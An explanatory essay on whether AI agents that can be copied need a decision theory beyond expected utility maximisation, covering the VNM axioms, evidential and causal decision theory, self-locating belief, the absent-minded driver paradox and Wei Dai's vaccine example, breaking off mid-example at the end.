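# Whether AI agents that can copy themselves need a decision theory beyond expected utility maximisation

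## Expected utility theory and agents that can be copied

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose when it is uncertain what will happen. The prevailing answer is expected utility theory. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number measuring how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (often abbreviated to VNM) gave this rule its best-known support by proving that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as though maximising such a total.

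The usual examples feature a person with one body and one set of memories. An owner can load a computer program on a hundred machines, or run it twice from one saved state, and someone else can simulate it to learn what it will do. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, has argued that expected utility theory applies only when there is no such copying, and that an AI able to copy itself needs something more general. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suspected a related problem with independence, one of the four VNM conditions. How far they are right depends on what counts as expected utility theory, and people use the label VNM for several different things.

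### The theorem about lotteries

A lottery, in the VNM sense, is a set of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. The prizes can be further lotteries, as when a coin toss decides which of two raffles someone enters. The theory assumes that only the final odds matter, so a raffle inside a raffle counts the same as a single raffle with the probabilities multiplied out. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms then constrain an agent's preferences among all such lotteries:

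- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C with enough A in it is better than B, and some mixture with enough C in it is worse than B.
- Independence: for any C, and any p greater than zero, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C.

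The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the larger sum of probability times u. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is hotter.

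The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure the relative strength of these preferences by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjusting the odds until the traveller has no preference. Suppose this happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75.

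By the theorem, that one indifference also determines how the traveller must choose between other lotteries. A fair coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam is worth 0.5. A 60% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the traveller must prefer the coin toss. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok is worth 4 and the two lotteries are worth 3 and 2.8, which leaves their order unchanged.

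The independence axiom lets expected utility theory add up the probability-weighted utilities of separate outcomes. Suppose a coin toss will send the traveller to Cardiff on tails, and to either Bangkok or Amsterdam, as the traveller chooses, on heads. If the traveller would choose Bangkok without the coin toss, independence requires the same choice with it. The rationale is that the coin lands only one way, so a trip to Cardiff that would have happened on tails cannot make Bangkok any worse on heads.

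Many people still violate the axiom. The economist Maurice Allais described the standard case in 1953. In one version, a lottery has a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, even though both changed in the same way. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this is a mistake, but their disagreement is about attitudes to risk and arises for a single person who chooses once.

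One argument that an AI should have preferences of this kind is that an agent without them can be exploited. If it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, a trader can swap its A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging a little for the last swap. The agent ends up with what it started with and less money. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the claim that sufficiently capable AI will therefore behave as an expected utility maximiser, and found that it fails as stated because nobody has an argument of this type for continuity. The closest example is an agent that would pay the same penny to avoid a 10% risk of something bad, a 1% risk, or any smaller risk. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales thinks more careful versions of the argument could do better. Even a successful version would show only that the AI acts *as if* it maximised expected utility,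 whatever goes on inside it.

### From acts to lotteries

People use the term VNM for much more than the theorem covers. The essay *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* uses "VNM agent" for an entity with a fixed utility function, and others use "VNM" for the whole theory of rational belief and choice. This loose usage is usually harmless, but it matters for copying because the theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given.

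The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem ranks lotteries, but it has no rule for working out which lottery an act produces. In an example with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means being dry and encumbered, which has a utility of 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains, with a utility of 0, and being dry and free if it doesn't, with a utility of 10. The expected utility is therefore 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it. To calculate the second figure, someone must first work out that leaving the umbrella is the lottery "wet with probability 0.6, dry and free with probability 0.4".

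The statistician Leonard Savage supplied one framework for answering it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage separated states, which are features of the world outside the agent's control (rain or no rain), from outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act is then a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If an agent's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over states, together with a utility function u, such that the agent ranks each act f by

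U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s), summed over all states s.

Savage derived probabilities from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given. His method restricts what can count as a state. Under the sure-thing principle, his counterpart to independence, the agent ignores any state in which two acts have the same outcome. This is reasonable only if the acts do not change the probabilities of the states. A smoker who treats "I live to ninety" as a state, and compares smoking with quitting within that state, will conclude that smoking has no downside. Savage's method needs states that smoking does not affect, such as how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco.

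The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the restriction and weighted each outcome by its probability *given* the act. In this approach, called evidential decision theory (EDT), the probability of outcome o under act A is P(A and o) / P(A), so the value of an act depends on which outcomes it is evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT) is closer to Savage's theory. It adds up the probabilities of the states in which doing A would lead to o, without conditioning those probabilities on A. The two methods agree when acts and states are probabilistically independent and each act and state together determine the outcome.

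Two agents that both maximise expected utility can choose differently when one of them treats its own act as settling what its copy does. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though it controlled both. To put numbers on this, suppose each robot can press a button or leave it. Their owner gains 10 if both press, 2 if neither does, and nothing if only one does, and both robots care only about the owner's gain. If one robot puts the chance that its twin will press at 0.1, whatever it does itself, then pressing has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and leaving the button has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it leaves the button. A robot that treats its own act as settling its twin's expects 10 for certain from pressing and 2 for certain from leaving the button,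 so it presses.

Neither robot has violated a VNM axiom, and each took the better of the lotteries it believed were on offer. They disagree about which lotteries those were, and examining their preferences among lotteries can't settle which robot is right.

### Updating, and beliefs about where one is

The theorem also doesn't cover learning. The standard theory handles learning by Bayesian updating, or conditionalization. After learning E and nothing else, the agent's new probability for H is its old probability for H and E together, divided by its old probability for E. Suppose the barometer falls on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Then a falling barometer raises the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82, which further strengthens the case for taking the umbrella.

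Conditionalization rules out possibilities and never restores them, so an agent that updates this way stays certain of anything it becomes certain of. This is fine for a belief about the atomic number of lead, but a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should lose that certainty within half an hour. The problem arises with beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated the difference with two gods who know every fact about their world. One throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is.

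Lewis thought that admitting self-locating beliefs would change decision theory "very little", because the theory could work as before once possible worlds were replaced with possible worlds that have a position marked in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports a general consensus that the updating rule, at least, needs amending or supplementing. Some proposed amendments are fairly mild, such as matching Thursday's confidence that it rained yesterday to Wednesday's confidence that it is raining today. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who arrived at the same replacement rule as Christopher Meacham, showed that it keeps the traditional virtues of conditionalization. Under the usual idealisations, it alone maximises expected accuracy, and only agents who follow it are safe from a series of bets over time that adds up to a sure loss. Any agent that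 keeps track of time needs some such repair, even if it is never copied, so the failure of plain conditionalization is weak evidence that copying in particular defeats the standard theory.

### Copies that cannot tell which they are

A copy of an agent is another running instance of the same decision-making program. Copies are indistinguishable when they have the same memories and observations, so that none can tell which one it is. Two instances started from one saved state are indistinguishable until their inputs differ. After that they are still copies, but each has information that could help it tell which one it is.

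The standard models do not easily accommodate agents that can be copied. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent in these models to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sends in button presses and gets back pictures. But an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, which may therefore contain other instances of it. It is then no longer obvious which events count as the agent's own inputs and outputs.

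*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of uncertainty that indistinguishable copies can have. The first is about which possible world is actual. Someone who wakes without an alarm and doesn't know whether it is seven or eight has this kind of uncertainty, even though it sounds like doubt about one's location in time, because in any one possible world the sleeper wakes that morning at exactly one time. Facts about human sleep are therefore relevant to it. The second kind is about which person one is within a single world. In a case due to the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr Evil receives a credible message that somebody has made a duplicate of him, with the same experiences. Both inhabit the same world, so even a complete description of it would leave the reader of the message unsure which one he is.

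A location probability is the probability an agent gives to being at one place, time or copy rather than another within a world. Adlam points out that no physical process assigns a person to being Dr Evil or the duplicate, so there are no facts about such a process for the probability to reflect. Adlam concludes that no particular values for location probabilities are rationally compelling. Others hold that an agent with no reason to favour either possibility should split its confidence equally.

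A small detail can turn a question about one's own location into a question about the world. Adlam imagines that someone makes two copies of a person, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before the copies see their hair, each can ask which copy it is, which is purely a question about location. But if one of the dyes stings, the copy with sore eyes can ask whether the stinging dye is the blue one, which is a question about the world.

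Many of the hard cases for an AI combine uncertainty about which possible world is actual with uncertainty about the agent's location in that world. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program runs once (heads) or twice in identical rooms (tails). There are two possible worlds and three positions a running instance might occupy. The chance of heads is a probability about the world, while the chance of being in the second room, given tails, is a probability about location. What a running instance should believe about the coin may depend on how these two kinds of probability are combined.

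### Slepnev's argument

Slepnev's case for a more general theory is about exactly such mixtures. It runs as follows:

1. An AI that maximises utility may be able to create copies of itself.
2. Whether each copy exists, and what it knows, can depend on events in the world.
3. Where there is no copying, Bayesian rationality and expected utility maximisation together solve the problem of how to decide.
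4. Where there is copying, that solution fails.
5. So anyone who wants to build such an AI needs a general theory that covers both cases.

Slepnev wants this theory to be as well founded as the Bayesian one, to lead to reasonable decisions when there are copies, and to be reflectively consistent, meaning that an AI following it would not promptly rewrite itself to follow a different one. Slepnev's preferred candidate is updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior beliefs, without first updating them on what it has observed. Slepnev grants that UDT still has many gaps.

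Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny for software, at least as claims about what could happen. Bales disputes whether advanced AI will maximise utility, but the argument is addressed to people who want to build an AI that does.

Premise 3 is more favourable to the standard theory than many decision theorists would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to expected utility: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Copying is not among them, and an agent that is never copied can face all four. Slepnev could accept this and claim only that copying adds a new difficulty to any that already exist.

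Most of the disagreement is over premise 4, partly because "fails" can mean several things. Wei Dai suspects that the independence axiom makes no sense for location probabilities, which would put the fault in the VNM theorem's assumptions. One commenter replied that an agent whose possible futures interact has represented them wrongly, and that faulting the standard model requires a case that another model handles better. The example of the two robots suggests a milder failure, in which the axioms hold but it is hard to work out what an act brings about. That reading also changes the conclusion, because the AI could keep expected utility theory but would need to add to it. *Why you must maximize expected utility* reflects this attitude, since it defends the VNM axioms as groundwork for a series on updateless reasoning about which observer one is.

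Slepnev gives a more specific reason for premise 4. Slepnev represents copying by an information set, a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. If the set has more than one point, the probability of being at a given point may depend on the act the agent is deliberating about, in which case the agent cannot work out that probability before choosing. The same problem can arise for a single agent that forgets.

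## The absent-minded driver as a model of copying

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. Each branch is an action by the agent or a chance event, and each path from the root ends in an outcome with a utility. Decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set. The agent therefore has the same actions available at every point in the set, and its policy must specify the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, at each one.

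An agent can be unsure which point of an information set it is at without having forgotten anything. Someone who has no forecast and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, is at one of two points, one where rain is coming and one where it isn't. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines perfect recall at an information set by the history leading to each point in it, meaning the information sets the agent passed through and the actions it took, in order. The agent has perfect recall there if these histories are all the same. If they differ, it has forgotten something, like a walker who turned left or right at a fork and can't remember which. Absentmindedness is the form of imperfect recall in which one point in an information set lies on the path to another, so the agent can face the same choice twice without knowing, the second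 time, that it has faced it before.

If an agent has perfect recall, it makes no difference when it decides. A policy that is best at the start remains best at every point the agent reaches, and a policy that looks best at every such point is also best at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that both claims can fail when the agent forgets.

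### Copies, erased memories and teams

Suppose the owner of a program starts it from a saved state and asks it to answer "stop" or "go". If it answers "stop", the job ends and is worth nothing. If it answers "go", the owner wipes its memory of the question and asks again, and this time "stop" makes the job worth 4 and "go" makes it worth 1. The program has these rules but can't tell whether it is being asked for the first or second time.

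The owner could instead leave the first instance running after it answers "go" and put the second question to a new instance started from the same saved state. Or the owner could ask two employees who have the same written instructions, can't talk to each other and don't know who is asked first. All three arrangements give the same tree, with two decision points in one information set and the second reachable only by answering "go" at the first.

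Piccione and Rubinstein trace the team version to John Isbell, who in 1957 treated the decision maker as an organisation of agents with the same interests, acting at different moments on simple instructions. Tewolde and colleagues use this version for teams that cannot communicate, and add examples from AI. A developer who tests an AI in a simulation doesn't want it to be able to tell the test from real use, so the AI also has to forget whether it has been in the simulation before. A medical AI that screens blood donors may have to delete what it learned about the people it turned away.

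The analogy between forgetting and copying is weaker when the copies exist side by side. The two robots that can each press a button act at the same time, but a tree has to put one robot's decision above the other's. This order doesn't affect the payoffs, because the lower robot doesn't know what the upper one did. Both robots exist whatever either of them does, so each can assign probability 1/2 to being the one on the left before deciding anything. In the owner's job, the second instance exists only if the first answers "go", so the chance of being the second instance depends on how the program answers. Slepnev's worry about location probabilities therefore applies to the job but not to the robots.

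The tree also has only one utility at the end of each path. This works for two employees who both want the job to go well. If each copy wanted money in its own account, they would value the same outcome differently, and the problem would be a game between two players.

### The plan made in the bar

Piccione and Rubinstein's example has the same decision tree as the owner's job. A driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), and the second leads home (4). A driver who takes neither sleeps at a motel at the end of the road (1). The exits look alike, and the driver knows it will be impossible to remember at an exit whether there was one before it. In many puzzles about correlated choices, somebody else predicts what the agent will do, but *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the two choices here are correlated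 only because the driver's memory is poor.

Let p be the chance of continuing at each exit. The driver ends up at the first exit with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p), and at the motel with probability p². The expected utility of the plan is therefore

U(p) = 0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so the best deterministic plan is to continue and sleep at the motel. Tossing a fair coin at each exit yields 1.25 on average. The best plan is to continue with probability p = 2/3, where the slope of U, 4 − 6p, is zero and the expected payoff is 4/3. Randomising helps because the driver gets home only by continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second, which is impossible if the driver always takes the same action.

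Isbell proved that randomising can be strictly better than every deterministic policy only if the agent is absentminded. If no path crosses an information set more than once, expected utility is linear in each of the policy's probabilities, so it can be maximised by setting each one to 0 or 1. The driver can cross the same information set twice, which adds a p² term to expected utility and allows it to peak at a value of p between 0 and 1.

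The driver has to randomise separately at each exit. If he tossed a coin once in the bar and followed the result at both exits, he would end up at either the motel or the disastrous area, for an expected payoff of at most 1. This matters for software because programs commonly get their random numbers by applying a formula to a starting number called a seed. Two copies restored from the same saved state, including the seed, would draw the same numbers and always act alike. They need a source of randomness outside the saved state to carry out the 2/3 plan.

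### The same choice at an exit

The first case is a driver who has no coin and plans to continue at every exit. On reaching an exit, the driver reasons that this plan leads past both exits, so this one is equally likely to be either. Exiting now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth only 1. But if the driver always exits, they never reach the second exit, so this must be the first and they should continue after all.

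A coin breaks the circle but leaves the conflict with the plan. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 sees the first exit on every trip and the second exit on two trips out of three, so over many trips three in every five exits seen are first exits. Thirding, the rule that weights a possibility by how many indistinguishable decision points it contains, gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + p) = 3/5. Suppose the driver holds that number fixed and considers a new chance of continuing, q, for this exit and any later one. The expected payoff is

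V(q) = 3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

The first bracket is the value of q at the first exit, which equals its value when the driver is planning in the bar. The second is its value at the second exit. Keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6, but V is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8. The driver now wants to exit twice as often as planned. Judged from the bar, however, a plan with p = 1/3 is worth only 1, the same as always continuing.

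Nothing obvious justifies the change. The driver was certain in the bar that an exit would come up, and still wants the same things. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a clash between two principles that both seem sound. One is that people should not revise a plan unless they have new information or new wants. The other is that they should always do whatever has the highest expected payoff given their current beliefs.

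### A probability that depends on the choice

The figure of 3/5 is correct for a driver who continues with probability 2/3. A driver who always used 1/3 would reach the second exit on only one trip in three, and so should give the first exit a probability of 3/4. With that belief, the best value of q is 1/2. But a driver who uses 1/2 should give the first exit a probability of 2/3, and then the best value is 5/12. In general, a driver who has been using p should, by this reasoning, switch to (4 − 3p)/6. Repeated switching converges to 4/9, the only value from which the driver has no reason to switch. Judged from the bar, 4/9 is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so a driver who requires this consistency gets less than the 4/3 that was available.

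An ordinary expected utility calculation starts from probabilities that the agent has before choosing, such as a 0.6 chance of rain that doesn't depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella. The driver has no such probability, because the chance that this is the second exit depends on what the driver does at exits. Piccione and Rubinstein relate this to Savage's requirement that a state be independent of the act, which "this is the second exit" does not meet. They mention but do not adopt the option of giving up expected utility maximisation on current beliefs at information sets like this one. In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2023) identify a further mismatch with Savage's theory, in which states exclude one another, because a driver who reaches the second exit has already been at the first on the same trip.

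One might hope to repair the calculation by letting the belief vary with the choice. The driver would put 1/(1 + p) into the formula in place of the fixed 3/5 and only then look for the best p. The expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. This is still not 2/3, because the formula averages over exits seen. A trip past both exits counts twice in the average but pays out once. (Some other rules for the location probability do lead back to 2/3.)

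Milano and Perea defend 0.53. They divide every trip into two periods. In the second, the driver is either at the second exit or on the road from the first exit to the disastrous area. Seeing an exit rules out being on that road, so in their view the driver learns something on the highway and can choose differently there without being inconsistent. This may explain the change of mind, but the expected payoff of 0.53, calculated at the bar, is about 1.28. Someone who had to program the driver in advance, and cared only about where the trip ends, would still choose 2/3.

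### Planning and acting

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting do raise different considerations, but that there is no paradox. They argued that the calculation that led to 1/3 overstates the driver's control. In the bar, the driver can choose a single probability of continuing for both exits, but on the highway the driver controls only the choice at the present exit and must take behaviour at the other as given, while knowing that the same reasoning applies there.

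Let c be the probability with which the driver expects to continue at the other exit. The probability that this is the first exit is then 1/(1 + c). Exiting pays 4 if this is the second exit and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 4c/(1 + c). Continuing pays 1 if this is the second exit. If this is the first, continuing leads to the second exit, where the expected payoff is 4 − 3c. The expected value of continuing is therefore (4 − 2c)/(1 + c). The driver should continue for certain if c is below 2/3 and exit for certain if c is above 2/3, but in both cases this differs from what the driver expects to do at the other exit. At c = 2/3 both acts are worth 1.6, so the driver can continue with probability 2/3 at this exit while expecting to do the same at the other.

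Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this method, and proved that a policy that is best at the planning stage always passes its test, whatever the payoffs. The method works even if there is another motel, worth 1, at the first exit, a case where Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, thought it would fail. The plan is then worth 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2, and on the highway exiting and continuing are equally good exactly when c = 1/2.

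Schwarz has a better objection. If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, every probability of continuing at this one has the same expected payoff, 1.6, so the driver has no reason to choose 2/3 here. It is then unclear why a driver who knows this should be confident of choosing 2/3 at the other exit. The method can confirm the plan for a driver who already has it in mind, but it gives no reason to arrive at it.

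The test can also confirm a bad policy. Suppose each of the two robots expects the other to leave its button alone. Leaving the button then earns their owner 2 and pressing it earns nothing, so leaving it passes the test, although they would earn 10 if both pressed. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example in which one person chooses, forgets the choice and chooses again. So an AI that checked only whether it could gain by changing a single copy's act might settle on a policy much worse than the best one for all its copies.

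The reply left open why the driver's probabilities should change when he receives no news. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) isolates this question by removing the driver's choice. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and cannot remember whether the car has already passed one. At the start, the chance that the car will pass both exits is 1/4. On reaching an exit, the passenger assigns a probability of 2/3 to its being the first, which raises the chance of passing both to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

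Suppose someone offers a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The passenger should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, and buy it at an exit, where it gains $3.33. Buying at every exit makes an average profit of $5 per trip, even as judged from the start, because the passenger holds one ticket if the car leaves at the first exit and two if it goes further. The ticket is a bad buy at the first exit and a good one at the second, and the passenger can't buy at one without buying at the other. A probability that changes without new information can therefore be harmless, at least for bets that someone offers again at every exit. The driver's case is different because the destination pays out only once per trip.

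### Whether the driver controls the other exit

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a response to several commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) agreed that the paradox goes away if the driver is assumed to control only the present exit, but they saw nothing that forces this assumption. They asked why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event, with no bearing on another exit where the circumstances are identical. They also rejected the idea that the driver must have a coin. Without one, no policy passes the test, since a driver who expects to continue should exit and a driver who expects to exit should continue.

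The first of these complaints is especially strong for software. Two instances of a deterministic program give the same output when they have the same state and input, so a case in which only one of them acts differently cannot arise. A causal decision theorist can reply that each instance should still consider that case when choosing, because neither instance's act causes the other's. This is the same dispute as the one about the two robots, and the driver's payoffs do not settle it.

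The economist Itzhak Gilboa went further than Aumann and colleagues and replaced the driver with two separate agents. Chance decides which of them is at the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both use the same policy, the only stable one is again to continue with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein found another stable arrangement, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The pair gets home whenever the agent that continues comes first, so the arrangement has an expected payoff of 2. A team is a poor model of copying in this respect, because two employees could agree in advance on who takes which role, while the driver or a set of indistinguishable copies couldn't tell which role was theirs.

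Piccione and Rubinstein also restated the paradox as a problem about a computer program. The driver runs the program at every exit, and it calculates the rational chance of continuing. Before acting on the answer, the driver can type Y to accept it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a different fixed chance from then on. If the program is rational, one would expect the driver always to type Y. But if it gives 2/3, and the driver believes that any earlier response was Y, then typing N has the higher expected payoff for every replacement chance between 0 and 2/3. Only when the program gives 4/9 does no replacement have a higher expected payoff.

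This matters for Slepnev's requirement that an AI's decision theory not lead it to rewrite itself. An AI that used the driver's reasoning at an exit would keep a program that gives 4/9 and discard one that gives 2/3, while anyone choosing between them in the bar would do the opposite. The requirement needs to specify when the AI considers rewriting itself, and with which beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein said that 4/9 would fail other tests. They had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, though their first paper described committing to the plan made in the bar as the normative rule of behaviour.

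Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that games with several players and imperfect recall may have no equilibrium when players randomise afresh at each information set. They see this as a sign of conceptual confusion already present in the driver's one-person problem.

### The ten-day envelope game

Slepnev devised a variation in which the agent's choice does not affect the number of decisions. Each day for ten days, a player chooses between a red envelope and a blue one and keeps whatever is inside. One of the two contains $1,000. Each morning a pill erases the player's memory of which day it is and what has happened so far. On the first day, the money is in the red envelope with probability 0.6. On each of the other nine days, it is in the envelope that the player did *not* pick on the first day.

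Always picking red earns $600 on average, all of it from the first day, and always picking blue earns $400. Let r be the chance of picking red each day. The chance of finding the money on the first day is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r). On each later day, the player finds it by picking a different colour from the first day's, which has probability 2r(1 − r). In thousands of dollars, the expected winnings are

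0.4 + 0.2r + 18r(1 − r).

The slope is 18.2 − 36r, so the best probability of picking red is 18.2/36 = 91/180, just over a half. Choosing red with this probability earns about $5,000.56, 56 cents more than a fair coin. The slight bias towards red exploits the first day's odds, and the rest of the money comes from being unable to predict one's own choices.

The player strictly prefers this randomised policy to both deterministic ones. This could not happen if the probabilities were fixed, because a mixture of two acts would then be worth a weighted average of the two. Here the probabilities vary because the contents of the sealed envelopes depend on the policy. The money is in today's red envelope with probability 0.06 if the player always picks red, and 0.96 if the player always picks blue. Whether the preference also violates the independence axiom depends on what counts as a lottery.

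The player's location probabilities, by contrast, cause no difficulty. All ten days happen whatever the player does, so each has a probability of 1/10. Slepnev's diagnosis therefore applies to more than uncertainty about one's location. The same difficulty arises for ten copies in ten rooms, all certain to exist, if one copy's choice determines what is in the others' envelopes. Even under the best policy, the money is in the red envelope on a given day with probability 0.505. A copy that treated this probability as fixed and considered only its own envelopes would always pick red, and if all ten did the same, they would earn $600 in total.

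## Whether copying breaks the independence axiom

The envelope player's preference for a randomised plan violates the independence axiom only if picking at random each day counts as a lottery between the two fixed plans. Wei Dai argued in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that the axiom stops making sense when an agent is unsure where it is in the world.

### Why location probabilities might be different

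Dai starts from the usual rationale for independence, which is that only one possible world is actual. An agent can therefore value an act's consequences in each world separately and then average the values.

Now suppose a program is running in two rooms and p is the chance of being in the first. Both rooms are real, so what happens in one can affect the value of an act in the other. Dai describes two ways this can happen. The rooms can interact physically, so that an act in one changes what the same act achieves in the other, and "the consequences of this act in this room" has no definite meaning. Or the agent can care about how the results in the two rooms combine, in which case the consequences in one room have no definite utility. Either way, the agent can't value each room separately and average the results.

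Dai also asked what A and C could stand for in pA + (1−p)C when p is a location probability. If they are what happens in each room, the agent may have no fixed preference between them. If they are histories of the whole world, the formula assigns two different histories to one world, which Dai called nonsensical. Dai concluded that a location probability would have to get its meaning from its role in some extended decision theory. Until someone supplies that theory, Dai thought, it is unclear what people are disagreeing about when they argue over such probabilities.

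### Two copies and two vaccines

In Dai's example of the second problem, someone copies a sleeping person. The original and the clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Both want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works.

Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to be the one that does. If both copies press A, or both press B, the chance that somebody is protected is 1/2. If both press C, somebody is certain to be protected, so they should press C.

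But what is "I receive vaccine A" worth? If the other copy has vaccine A, receiving A as well leaves the chance of success at 1/2, while receiving B would raise it to 1. If the other copy has vaccine B, the values are the other way round. Dai turned this into a violation of independence. Let A and B mean "I receive vaccine A" and "I receive vaccine B", and let p be the chance of being the original. The axiom allows any third option in the mixture, so it implies both of these:

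- A is preferred to B exactly when pA + (1−p)A is preferred to pB + (1−p)A.
- A is preferred to B exactly when pA + (1−p)B is preferred to pB + (1−p)B.

The first comparison is between both copies getting vaccine A and the copies getting different vaccines. The person prefers that they get different vaccines, so by independence the person does not prefer A to B. The second comparison is between the copies getting different vaccines and both getting vaccine B. The person again prefers different vaccines, so by independence the person does prefer A to B. One commenter objected that Dai had assumed a preference for A over B, which the example rules out. But the contradiction arises whether the person prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. The person could refuse to compare A with B, but that would violate completeness instead.

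The contradiction disappears if an outcome includes what happens to both copies. Pressing A then has the outcome "we both get vaccine A" in either room, and its expected value is p × ½ + (1−p) × ½ = ½. The expected value of pressing C is p × 1 + (1−p) × 1 = 1, so the location probability p cancels out in both cases. Slepnev restated the example as a game in which two people in numbered rooms win $100 each if they choose different numbers, and one of their buttons is labelled "my room number". He asked what was supposed to be interesting about it. Dai replied that game theory removes the paradox because it allows for interaction between players, but that its solution never uses the probability of being in a particular room.

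Dai revised this part of the argument in March 2024, after another reader questioned it, and concluded that the example is a stronger objection to causal decision theory (CDT) than to independence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), pressing C is strong evidence that the other copy presses C too, so it leads to a lottery between "I get A and the other gets B" and "I get B and the other gets A". That isn't a mixture of "we both get A" and "we both get B", so preferring it doesn't violate the axiom. Under CDT, Dai thought, the only consequence of pressing C would be a half chance of receiving each vaccine, and strictly preferring it would violate the axiom. The other reader doubted this, since even a causal reasoner should expect the other copy to press C with some probability. Both found the question confusing.

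It can be settled by including the other copy in the outcome and holding its act fixed, as CDT requires. Suppose one copy is certain that the other will press C, and assigns probability q to being the original. Pressing C then guarantees different vaccines, so success is certain. Pressing A gives different vaccines only if this copy is the original, so the chance of success is q + (1−q)/2. Pressing B gives different vaccines only if this copy is the clone, so the chance is (1−q) + q/2. C is therefore best if q is strictly between 0 and 1. The calculation again includes the location probability, and the lotteries make sense. They involve two different histories because, when the copies press different buttons, the result depends on which copy pressed which.

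CDT still has a difficulty here, because a copy that is certain the other will press A should press B, and if both copies reason from that expectation, both get vaccine B. The two robots with their buttons have the same problem. The problem in both cases concerns what one copy should expect of another, and neither case violates independence.

### A prize that only one press can win

Dai thought in 2024 that the argument from physical interaction might survive. A commenter on the original post had suggested a good test of it. In the test, an agent enters a room, presses one of two buttons and leaves. Someone erases its memory, and it enters and chooses again. Button X pays $100 with probability p at every press. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only if Y hasn't already paid.

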